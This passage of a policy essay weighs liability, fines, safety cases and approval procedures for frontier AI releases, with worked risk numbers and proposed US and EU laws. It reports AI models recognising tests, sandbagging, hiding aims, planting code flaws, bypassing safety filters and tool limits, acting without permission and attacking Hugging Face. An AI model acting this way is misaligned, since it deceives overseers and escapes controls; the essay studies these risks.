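| SB 53 or the RAISE Act, one certain fine for skipping them | About $2 billion | $1.7 billion | No |
| Article 101, with a 10% chance of the maximum fine | $1.86 billion | $1.7 billion | No |
| Article 101, with a 50% chance of the maximum fine | $1.3 billion | $1.7 billion | Yes |
| AI LEAD Act, if strict liability applies | $1.2 billion | $1.54 billion | Yes |
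| AI Agent Accountability Act, if the disaster is a hack and a court would require the precautions | $1.2 billion | $1.7 billion | Yes |
| New Jersey's A5607, if the victims aren't users | $2 billion | $1.7 billion | No |

The release stays profitable in every row, so none of these payments would stop it if no precautions were available. The CLAIM Act would make it easier to sue, but that could not stop the release either, because the developer still could not pay more than it is worth. But the precautions are cheap compared with the harm they prevent, and three of the rules could make the developer buy them.

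Article 101 gives the developer a financial reason to take the precautions only if the chance of the maximum fine is above about 21%. If the fine were 1% of turnover, the chance would have to be above about 64%. The Commission would also have to decide that leaving out the precautions broke the developer's duty to reduce systemic risks. The developer could avoid the duty by keeping the model out of Europe, but if a quarter of its $2 billion came from there, it would lose $500 million, which is more than the precautions would cost.

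An EU fine also has an advantage over liability when a developer underestimates the chance of disaster. Such a developer could skip precautions under the AI LEAD Act, as in the earlier example of strict liability. Under the EU rules, it would still face a fine if the Commission discovered the missing precautions, however unlikely it thought a disaster was. But the Commission can only fine a developer for leaving out precautions if it knows which ones a safe release needs.

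## What could a developer offer as proof of safety before deployment?

A regulator wouldn't need to know the right precautions in advance if developers had to show that their systems were safe. Some advocates of stricter rules would require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Critics reply that this amounts to a ban on AI development, because nobody knows what such a proof would look like. The rule would make sense if engineers already knew which designs were safe and officials only had to check that a company had used one. Critics expect that, without that knowledge, officials would either block everything or accept a poor substitute. A developer might submit a 6,000-page document that only a large compliance department could write, or prove something narrow, such as that its model never produces a racial slur.

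The critics are right about literal proof, but lawmakers can put the burden of proof on developers and still choose how strong the evidence must be. They also have to specify what developers must prove. In the running example, a developer that was 99% sure its release would not cause a disaster would leave a 1% chance of losing $5 trillion. That is $50 billion of expected harm from a release worth only $2 billion, even though many people would consider 99% certainty to be proof beyond reasonable doubt. Showing that the risk is below the break-even point of 0.04% would be much more useful.

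OpenAI has accepted a version of this burden. On 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. They would set common benchmarks using perplexity, which measures how well a model guesses what comes next in a passage, along with other tests. Perplexity could help determine when to require more evidence of safety from a developer, but it could not serve as that evidence because it reflects a model's ability more than its safety.

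### Proofs, numbers and reasoned arguments

A mathematical proof shows that a system has a certain property in every case the proof's assumptions cover. In 2009 researchers in Australia published a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system with roughly 8,700 lines of code, met its specification, assuming the hardware worked. A developer could use software like this to help contain an AI agent. But the developer couldn't prove in the same way that the agent itself was harmless, because nobody can write a complete specification of harm.

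A more modest option is a numerical bound, where the developer shows, with a stated level of confidence, that the chance of failure is below some figure. Aviation authorities want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody flies an aircraft for billions of hours before approving it, so engineers show that a system meets this limit by combining tests of the parts with arguments about how the parts work together.

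A developer could give reviewers a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) notes that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and *Safety Cases* (2024) counts six British industries that do.

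The developer starts with a safety claim, which includes how people will use the system and how much risk is acceptable. It divides this into smaller claims, explains why the main claim follows from them, and supports each smaller claim with evidence, such as test results or records of earlier use. Somebody then writes rebuttals, which are reasons why the evidence might mislead or an argument might fail. The developer has to answer them, add safeguards or narrow its claim. Finally, reviewers from the company, an auditor or the state decide whether the case is good enough. They should review it again whenever the system or its use changes.

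Rebuttals matter because the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote it had missed the danger. One reason was that the people involved assumed an aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be safe.

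### A safety case for a coding agent

Suppose the system in the running example is an agent that writes software for businesses. The disaster would be the agent planting hidden flaws in software that banks and hospitals use. The developer claims that the chance of this is below 0.04% if customers run the agent without internet access and have people review its code. It supports this claim with three arguments.

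| Argument | Evidence | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent couldn't do it | Specialists gave it better tools and extra training, but it still failed to plant flaws that experts missed | It may have underperformed on purpose, or customers may find better tools |
| Safeguards would stop it | Testers told the agent to plant flaws, and monitors and reviewers caught 95% of them | The agent might use tricks the testers didn't think of |
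| The agent wouldn't try | It behaved well in thousands of simulated jobs, and researchers found no hidden aims inside the model | A model with hidden aims might recognise the tests and behave well |

Suppose reviewers estimate a 20% chance that the agent could cause the disaster, a 2% chance that it would try if it could, and a 5% chance that the safeguards would fail if it tried. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.02%, so the case succeeds. But an agent capable of such an attack is probably better at avoiding detection. If the safeguards would fail 20% of the time against that agent, the risk is 0.08% and the case fails.

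A review process that catches 95% of flaws can have more than a 5% chance of failure. An agent that planted 14 flaws would more likely than not get at least one past the reviewers, unless the developer shut it down after the first alarm. Agents also find gaps that their developers did not expect. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using link-shortening services to get round limits on a tool for fetching web pages, and working around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact.

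As models improve, developers can rely less on the argument that a model can't cause harm. By 2024 Anthropic had already sketched hypothetical safety cases for models that might be able to cause a catastrophe. Since the July attack on Hugging Face, a leading developer can hardly claim that its agents can't break into other companies' computers.

The alignment claim, that the agent wouldn't try to cause a disaster, is the hardest to support. Testers can measure an agent's ability to attack, or the strength of its safeguards, by making it attack. But they can't safely give it a real chance to cause a disaster and see what it chooses. In a simulation, an agent that is waiting for a better opportunity behaves well, just as a trustworthy one does.

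Training can also teach a system to look successful without the system planning to deceive anyone. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe an experiment in which a robot was supposed to grasp objects. It instead put its gripper between the camera and the object, and the people judging it thought it had succeeded.

### What OpenAI published

In late September, OpenAI said that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", but says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants because complex new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

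OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise tests, and block runs that pass a set limit, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They should keep attacking their own containment systems to find weaknesses, and a run should pause automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert. Another member of the team writes a report looking for flaws in the safety case, as the Chinese journalist 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist can then each veto the run.

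These guidelines explain how to build a safety case for training, but they don't cover deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi argues that following them fully would be a huge improvement on current practice, but inadequate for a sufficiently advanced system. He wants OpenAI to treat an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This seems right, because a blocked attempt is evidence that the safeguard worked but also that the model would attempt a violation.

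By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and another before public release. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. During research it relies heavily on containment and trains frontier models without live internet access. Containment becomes harder after release, when customers want agents to work with real systems, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment at the stage when a failure could do the most damage.

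Alignment tests can still stop a bad release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after it performed worse on them than its predecessor. The model was less honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. A failed test is strong evidence against a release, though a pass is much weaker evidence for one.

### What Anthropic published

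Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is closer to a complete safety case. One of its eight main claims about misalignment is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive form that the company has not noticed. The report supports this with experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. Anthropic considers each of these enough to make such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

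Four moderately good reasons can make a strong case, but only if they wouldn't all fail together. A model that hid its aims well could mislead the alignment assessment, and earlier models could have done the same. Anthropic thinks that if this claim is wrong, its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm, so its case depends heavily on the argument that is hardest to test.

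Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes the alignment evidence in more detail. The company collected reports from early users, monitored use by its own staff, reviewed training data, ran an automated audit of the model's behaviour and examined its internal workings. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, Opus 5 tried to bypass safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish users' tasks, not pursue goals of its own. Monitoring found no malicious actions or attempts to evade oversight.

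Even at this low rate, a service producing 100 million outputs a day could have up to 10,000 attempts daily. The rate also includes only the attempts that Anthropic's monitors detected.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, in thousands of simulated scenarios. It added longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores so far, but notes that the testing still has limits. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

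In July, Anthropic had described this risk as very low. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Good audit scores had not revealed that the earlier rating was too confident. A rating of "low" is also hard to use as a standard. In the running example, risks of 0.02% and 0.2% might both sound low, but only the first would justify a release. In November, thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* tentatively accepted the same rating for a newer model, but said that Anthropic's way of reaching such judgements is ultimately a matter of "vibes".

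METR (2026) examined Opus 5.5 as an outside tester before release, but it studied how much the model could speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment.

### When a model recognises a test

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous hidden aims, and that a safe model passes a certain test 99% of the time. If a dangerous model doesn't recognise the test, it passes only 10% of the time, so a pass reduces the chance that the model is dangerous from 5% to about 0.5%. If it does recognise the test, it passes 95% of the time, so a pass reduces the chance only to 4.8%. Repeating the test adds little if the model recognises it every time.

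Anthropic warns in its August report that models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe, as Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Models may also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which would weaken the argument that they can't cause harm. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. That figure leaves out any suspicion the model did not express, and rates for newer models may differ. More realistic tests would help, but Anthropic accepts that its ways of measuring test recognition are imperfect.

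### Three million trials

A regulator might prefer a number to a long argument. Suppose a developer runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If each trial has a chance *p* of failing, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For a large number of trials, it is about

*p* = 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

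To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, the developer needs about three million trials without a failure. If it saw one failure, it would need about 4.7 million trials in total. An audit of 5,000 scenarios with no failures would show only that the rate is below 0.06%.

Even a one-in-a-million risk per task may be too high for a popular product. Suppose customers give the coding agent a billion tasks and any one of them could start the disaster. To keep the total risk below 0.04%, the chance per task would have to be below about 4 in 10 trillion, which would take 7.5 trillion trials to show. Aviation has the same problem. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years to show by testing alone that it fails no more than once in a billion flight hours.

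The formula also holds only if the trials resemble real use. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited use by employees had revealed new kinds of failure in a model designed for long tasks, which existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored access to a limited group. More trials of the old kind might not have found these failures, because a longer task gives a model more chances to do something unwanted.

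Deployment also makes failures less independent. Copies of a model share the same flaws, so the decisions of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were not independent. An attacker who finds an instruction that works once in a million attempts can keep using similar instructions. When the developer updates the model or gives it new tools, customers are using a different system from the one tested in the old trials.

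### The dangerous valley

Making a system safer can make the world worse off if it leads the developer to release a system that is still too dangerous. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley". Suppose alignment work reduces the risk in the running example from 1% to 0.1%, and then to 0.02%. The next table is for a developer worth $800 billion under strict liability, and excludes the cost of the alignment work.

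| Risk of disaster | Developer's gain from release | World's gain from release | Does it release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$6 billion | −$48 billion | No |
| 0.1% | $1.2 billion | −$3 billion | Yes |
| 0.02% | $1.84 billion | $1 billion | Yes |

At a risk of 1%, the developer keeps the system off the market to protect itself. Cutting the risk to 0.1% makes release profitable but leaves the world $3 billion worse off than if the system had not been released. The valley in this example, where release is profitable for the developer but harmful overall, runs from a risk of 0.04% to 0.25%. Better alignment can also make a product more useful, which would raise the developer's profit and the risk it was willing to take.

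Guest and colleagues point out that a developer could enter the valley by accident if it underestimated the risk. It could make the same mistake when deciding whether to continue training, because a very capable model may be dangerous even before release. They still think alignment work is extremely valuable, but want governments to be able to block releases that remain too risky. They also recommend strong security for model weights, so that a more reckless company can't steal a system and release it.

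Evidence that a model is safer than the last one therefore isn't enough to justify a release. Anthropic partly relied on such a comparison in July, when it rated Opus 5's alignment risk as very low. It had already given Fable 5 that rating and found nothing new to worry about in Opus 5. This reasoning depends on the earlier rating being right, and Anthropic changed its overall assessment to "low" less than six weeks later. A licensing authority would need much more precise evidence than that to block the version of the coding agent with a 0.1% risk but allow the one with a 0.02% risk.

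## Who would decide whether a model may be released, and by what standard?

Proposals for controlling AI releases differ mainly in who has to act and how much they have to prove. This matters when safety tests leave room for doubt, as they often do. If the developer needs permission, a doubtful model stays off the market, but if an official has to step in to stop the release, the same model goes on sale unless one does.

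### How drug approval works

The most familiar system of permission is the licensing of medicines by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a 1938 law, a company could generally start selling a new drug 60 days after applying, unless the FDA objected. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, kept finding it incomplete, and each time the 60 days started again. Thalidomide turned out to have caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. If Kelsey had done nothing, the company could have sold it across the United States. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require FDA approval before a company can sell a new drug.

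The drug company has to produce the evidence. After laboratory and animal tests, it sends the FDA a plan for human trials and waits 30 days, during which the FDA can put the trials on hold. The first phase usually tests the drug on 20 to 100 people to find a safe dose. The second tests it on up to several hundred patients, and the third on as many as 3,000. The company must then show that the drug is safe and effective for a particular use, and the FDA can refuse to approve it.

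After approval, the sponsor must still report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days, and the FDA can withdraw its approval. Merck took the painkiller Vioxx off the market in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial for a different use showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, asked whether this approach would suit frontier models. Carpenter is a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA. The paper defines approval regulation as minimum experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. The case for it is similar in both industries. It gives companies a reason to run experiments they might otherwise skip, and it gives customers some assurance about products they can't judge for themselves. But Carpenter and Ezell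 think that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons.

A licensing authority would find it hard to define the product it was approving. Every pill of an approved drug contains the compound tested in trials, but a developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or publish its weights. Requiring a new application after each change would be unworkable. If the authority allowed changes without one, it would end up licensing a system that nobody had tested.

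The harms are also poorly understood. Researchers running a drug trial can count heart attacks and compare the total with a control group's. Nobody has a full list of the ways a frontier model might cause harm, let alone a probability for each, and collecting more test data doesn't help if testers are measuring the wrong harms.

Drugs mostly harm the people who take them, so a trial with 3,000 patients limits the damage, but an AI system can also harm people who never used it. And while one sponsor is usually responsible for a drug, many parties handle an AI system. In the earlier example of the furniture retailer, a software company had switched off the step requiring human approval, which a licence for the underlying model would not have prevented.

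Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve testing methods, which could make approval more practical later. The FDA itself became stricter in stages. But a government that waits for good tests may wait too long, since companies have less reason to develop tests that nobody requires.

### What would stop a release

Three American proposals would give federal officials a role. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in July 2026. Anthropic has been circulating a third proposal, the draft AEGIS Act, which Politico published on 16 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after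 a safety backlash*).

| Design | What stops a release | Standard | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-style approval | The authority does nothing, or refuses | The developer shows that the model is safe enough | Not American law for AI models |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | The developer fails to take part in federal testing | Taking part, not passing | Before the Senate |
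| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary issues an order | Imminent catastrophic risk | In a House committee, with a revision under way |
| AEGIS draft | The Commerce Department persuades a federal judge | Foreseeable and imminent risk of mass harm from one of three causes | Private draft, with a revision promised |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission orders a restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure is necessary and appropriate | In force |
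| White House Accord | The company decides | The company's own controls | Voluntary |

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill looks most like drug licensing, because it would require developers to put an advanced model through a testing programme at the Department of Energy before releasing it. The department could demand the model's code, weights and training data. A company that released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. But the ban on release applies only to developers that don't cooperate, so one that did could apparently release a model that had failed every test. Because the department would use the results to propose permanent rules to Congress, the programme is better understood as preparation for an approval system.

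The FRONTIER Act would require a developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years to hire a private, independent verification organisation. A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would license these organisations, which could see unredacted records and would have to report at least every six months.

The bill sets verifiers an unusually economic standard, under which precautions are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is close to the calculation behind the 0.04% break-even risk in the running example, but the bill's standard would also count benefits to users. A verifier that put the risk at 0.1% could well decide that the precautions were inadequate.

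The developer could still release the model. It would have 14 days to say how it planned to respond, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the plan was good enough. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaches such as refusing access or failing to reply, but it doesn't clearly penalise a developer that replies on time and rejects the advice.

To stop the model, the commerce secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk, "present or impending", of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The secretary could then suspend training, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and each renewal would need a new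 finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Disobeying the order could cost up to $10 million a day.

The AEGIS draft uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge in Washington before it could act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary acts first and the court reviews the order afterwards, so the model stays off the market during the review. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that, under the AEGIS draft, the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers help with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

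In Europe, a developer has to notify the Commission when a model crosses a threshold of computing power, but does not need permission to release it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to test models, appoint outside experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". A developer that ignores the order risks a fine. This standard gives the Commission much more freedom than either American proposal would give the commerce secretary, although the Commission still has to notice the problem and act.

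Under Illinois's frontier safety law, SB 315, an outside auditor can tell the state that a developer has skipped a test it promised to run, but the developer does not need the auditor's permission to release a model.

President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the accord but argued that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

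Other members of Congress have proposed rules that would leave officials less to decide. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing* describes two of them. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a working way to shut their systems down, and a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligent AI. A ban would remove the need to judge each release, but someone would still have to decide whether a new model counted as superintelligent.

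### One agent, three procedures

The coding agent from the earlier safety case had a 0.02% risk of causing a $5 trillion disaster if its safeguards failed 5% of the time, and a 0.08% risk if they failed 20% of the time. The expected harm is therefore either $1 billion or $4 billion, and the release is worth $2 billion. Suppose the two failure rates are equally likely, and another 90 days of tests would show which is right.

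Under drug-style approval, the developer can't rule out the higher failure rate, so the authority refuses approval until the developer has run the tests. If the tests show that the safeguards fail only 5% of the time, the authority approves the agent and the world gains $1 billion. Otherwise the agent stays off the market. Before anyone knows the result, the expected value of this procedure is $500 million, minus the cost of the delay. An overworked authority might also never reach a decision, which would lose the whole benefit.

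Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer can start selling the agent once it publishes a report on the agent. The verifier calculates an average risk of disaster of 0.05%, which means $2.5 billion of expected harm for $2 billion of benefit, and recommends running the 90 days of tests before release. The developer replies that it will run them while customers use the agent, which the verifier calls inadequate. The commerce secretary then has to decide whether a 1 in 2,000 chance of disaster is "impending". The secretary might decide that it is, because a dangerous agent is already on sale, or that it isn't, because nothing suggests an attack is coming.

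If the secretary does nothing, the release leaves the world $500 million worse off on average. A provisional order expires after 45 days, when the tests are half finished. To keep the agent off the market for the remaining 45 days, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings, and may have to defend those findings at a hearing.

The AEGIS draft makes it even less likely that anyone stops the agent. An evaluator has to alert the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment that finds an imminent risk, but these results probably don't show one. If the evaluator does alert the department, the department would still have to decide to go to court. Its evidence would be that experts disagree about whether the safeguards fail 5% or 20% of the time. A judge who has to find that a disaster is imminent would probably refuse, and the agent would stay on sale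 throughout.

With stronger evidence, the procedures would lead to more similar decisions. If the agent had escaped from a test and started planting flaws in a bank's software, the secretary could suspend it at once, and a judge might well agree. The choice of procedure matters most when a model looks dangerous but nobody can show that it's about to do something terrible, which may be true of most hard cases.

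### Nineteen days in June

Even without an AI safety law, the US government has already forced a leading developer to withdraw its best models. Anthropic halted access to two models on 12 June 2026 because of export controls, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

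The Commerce Department uses export controls to keep sensitive technology away from foreigners, so the restrictions covered only foreign users. But a company can't easily check the nationality of everyone who uses a chatbot, so the restrictions worked as a ban. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that Anthropic cut off everyone to avoid the risk of breaking the rules. The immediate reason for the restrictions was a vulnerability in Claude Fable, though people disagreed about how serious it was. LawAI, a legal think tank, leaves open whether the decision was wise. Commentators also speculated about the administration's motives, since it had barred Anthropic from the Pentagon in February.

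LawAI calls the result a "de facto licensing regime", but it gave developers few of the protections of a formal one. No published standard set out how serious a vulnerability had to be before the government would act, or whether a rival with the same flaw would be treated the same way. The 2018 statute behind most commercial export controls also exempts decisions made under it from the usual rulemaking procedures and from much of the usual court review. Such discretion helps in an emergency, because officials can act before the evidence is complete. But it also lets them act for bad reasons, and a developer that wants its models back may find it easier to please the government than to fix the flaw.

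Export controls are also badly matched to the danger. They apply when foreigners get access, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face a few weeks later were experimental models inside OpenAI.

Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the AEGIS draft would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. In June the Commerce Department could act without a judge, but under the draft it would need one, and no other department or official could suspend a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this change because it lost access to its own products, though that doesn't make the change wrong. The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether an administration could still use export controls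 by citing another reason, such as espionage.

### How high should the threshold be?

Critics of both texts think the government would have to wait too long. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading labs have disclosed has caused $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. Both texts also cover the risk of such harm, so this record doesn't settle the matter. But officials might struggle to argue that a system that had so far only copied some datasets was about to kill more than 50 people.

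The argument for a high threshold is that stopping a useful product is a drastic step, and the threshold protects developers from officials who are nervous, mistaken or hostile. The June suspension makes that a fair concern, but it is a stronger reason to set clear limits on the power to ban than to deny the government any other powers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. In the example of the coding agent, a power to require 90 days of tests would be enough. The difficulty there is the word "imminent", since the feared loss is 5,000 times the $1 billion figure.

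Amodei seems to have moved away from that word too. InfoCom reports that on 30 November he published an outline of possible legislation under which the government could block training or release when a model's abilities pass set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. He also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a more powerful model to help build its successors. Like the 1938 drug law, this would give outsiders time to object but let the company continue if they don't. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself.

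Casar replied that blog posts are nice but laws are better, and again called for a ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's lobbying may also be more cautious than its chief executive's essay. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* relays a report from unnamed sources that a deal on a Senate bill stalled partly because Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to seek injunctions.

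### Should developers pay their own evaluators?

Developers could pay evaluators under the AEGIS draft, and they would hire their own verifiers under the FRONTIER Act. The AEGIS draft forbids fees that depend on the result, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please its client. The draft also lets evaluators certify themselves. Stanciuc reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price, although CNA quotes Bullock calling the proposal "pretty reasonable" overall.

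Good evidence for this worry comes from another industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. The factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, regardless of the true level. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and checked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

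Fathom argues that competition can work if the government licenses the verifiers and holds them to account. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended a fix. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has the opposite worry from Bullock's. It thinks verifiers will have an incentive to audit aggressively and developers will respond by making their models refuse lawful speech.

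A verifier could protect its licence by recommending a long list of fixes and keep its client by not pressing for any of them. The threat of losing a licence is also weak if disasters are rare, because a careless verifier could collect fees for years before anyone found out. Victims couldn't add much pressure, because the bill gives verifiers immunity from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. The Gujarat arrangement seems better. A levy on developers could fund a central pool to pay verifiers, and the under secretary could assign them. Random assignment would be less useful with only three or four qualified firms, but a developer at least couldn't dismiss a verifier that had criticised it.

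### Federal law or state law

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. Its sponsors' summary names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still enforce general laws and child-protection rules. The AEGIS draft would override state laws on similar subjects. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law. After the criticism in October, it told lawmakers that the draft's wording was "not precise enough" and would change.

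Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports Obernolte's argument that developers need clear national rules instead of a patchwork of state laws. The FRONTIER Act is also tougher than California's SB 53 in some ways. Both set a maximum of $1 million per violation, but the FRONTIER Act would count each day as a new violation, so a developer that hid an incident for 80 days past the deadline could owe $80 million. No state audit gives officials the power to suspend a model nationwide.

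Federal pre-emption has opponents in both parties. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. States have already passed their own laws, while Congress has failed for years to pass one and might not update a weak law if it did. If a future administration chose not to enforce the federal rules, the states would have no rules of their own to enforce instead. The bill partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general sue for some federal penalties, but they couldn't order a suspension.

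One compromise, which Amodei's November outline supports, is for federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act along these lines. Her version would override only less strict state laws and would add audits for the use of AI to build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. State rules could still differ under a federal minimum, and many of the bill's supporters are drawn to it because it would make them uniform.

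According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. There is no sign that the House has passed the bill, which will lapse in January unless Congress acts first. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, so Trahan can reintroduce it with her party in the majority, though President Trump could still veto it.

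## What would pre-deployment requirements cost, and who would bear it?

A frontier developer would probably spend a few million dollars per model producing the evidence for a safety review. Waiting for the result could cost hundreds of millions, and customers would share that loss. Whether a review is worthwhile therefore depends much more on how long it takes and how dangerous the model might be than on the cost of producing the evidence.

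### Tests, documents and audits

Automated tests are fairly cheap. Running a leading model once through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, costs several hundred dollars, according to *EarlyEval* (2026), and a longer test can cost more than $2,200. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports about $46,000 for 242 runs, or $190 each. At about a dollar per problem, the three million trials that would show a failure rate below one in a million would cost $3 million. But the 7.5 trillion trials for the popular coding agent would cost $7.5 trillion, more than the disaster would cost.

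Developers also have to pay people to design the tests, look for unexpected failures and write up the results. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates these costs for a strict draft of the EU's rules on general-purpose models. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, a developer would spend about €640,000 on five extra staff for just over five months, €410,000 on outside evaluators and €360,000 on documentation and quality management. The total of €1.4 million is 0.07% of the €2 billion the developer would invest in such a model. These are rough estimates from an organisation that wanted stricter rules, and the EU later adopted a different text.

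A thorough outside audit would probably cost more, because it needs specialists in security and governance as well as in testing AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that an audit should count as valid only while its assumptions hold, and notes that developers may update AI systems far more often than companies in other regulated industries change their products. If ten updates a year each needed a $1 million review, the reviews would cost $10 million a year.

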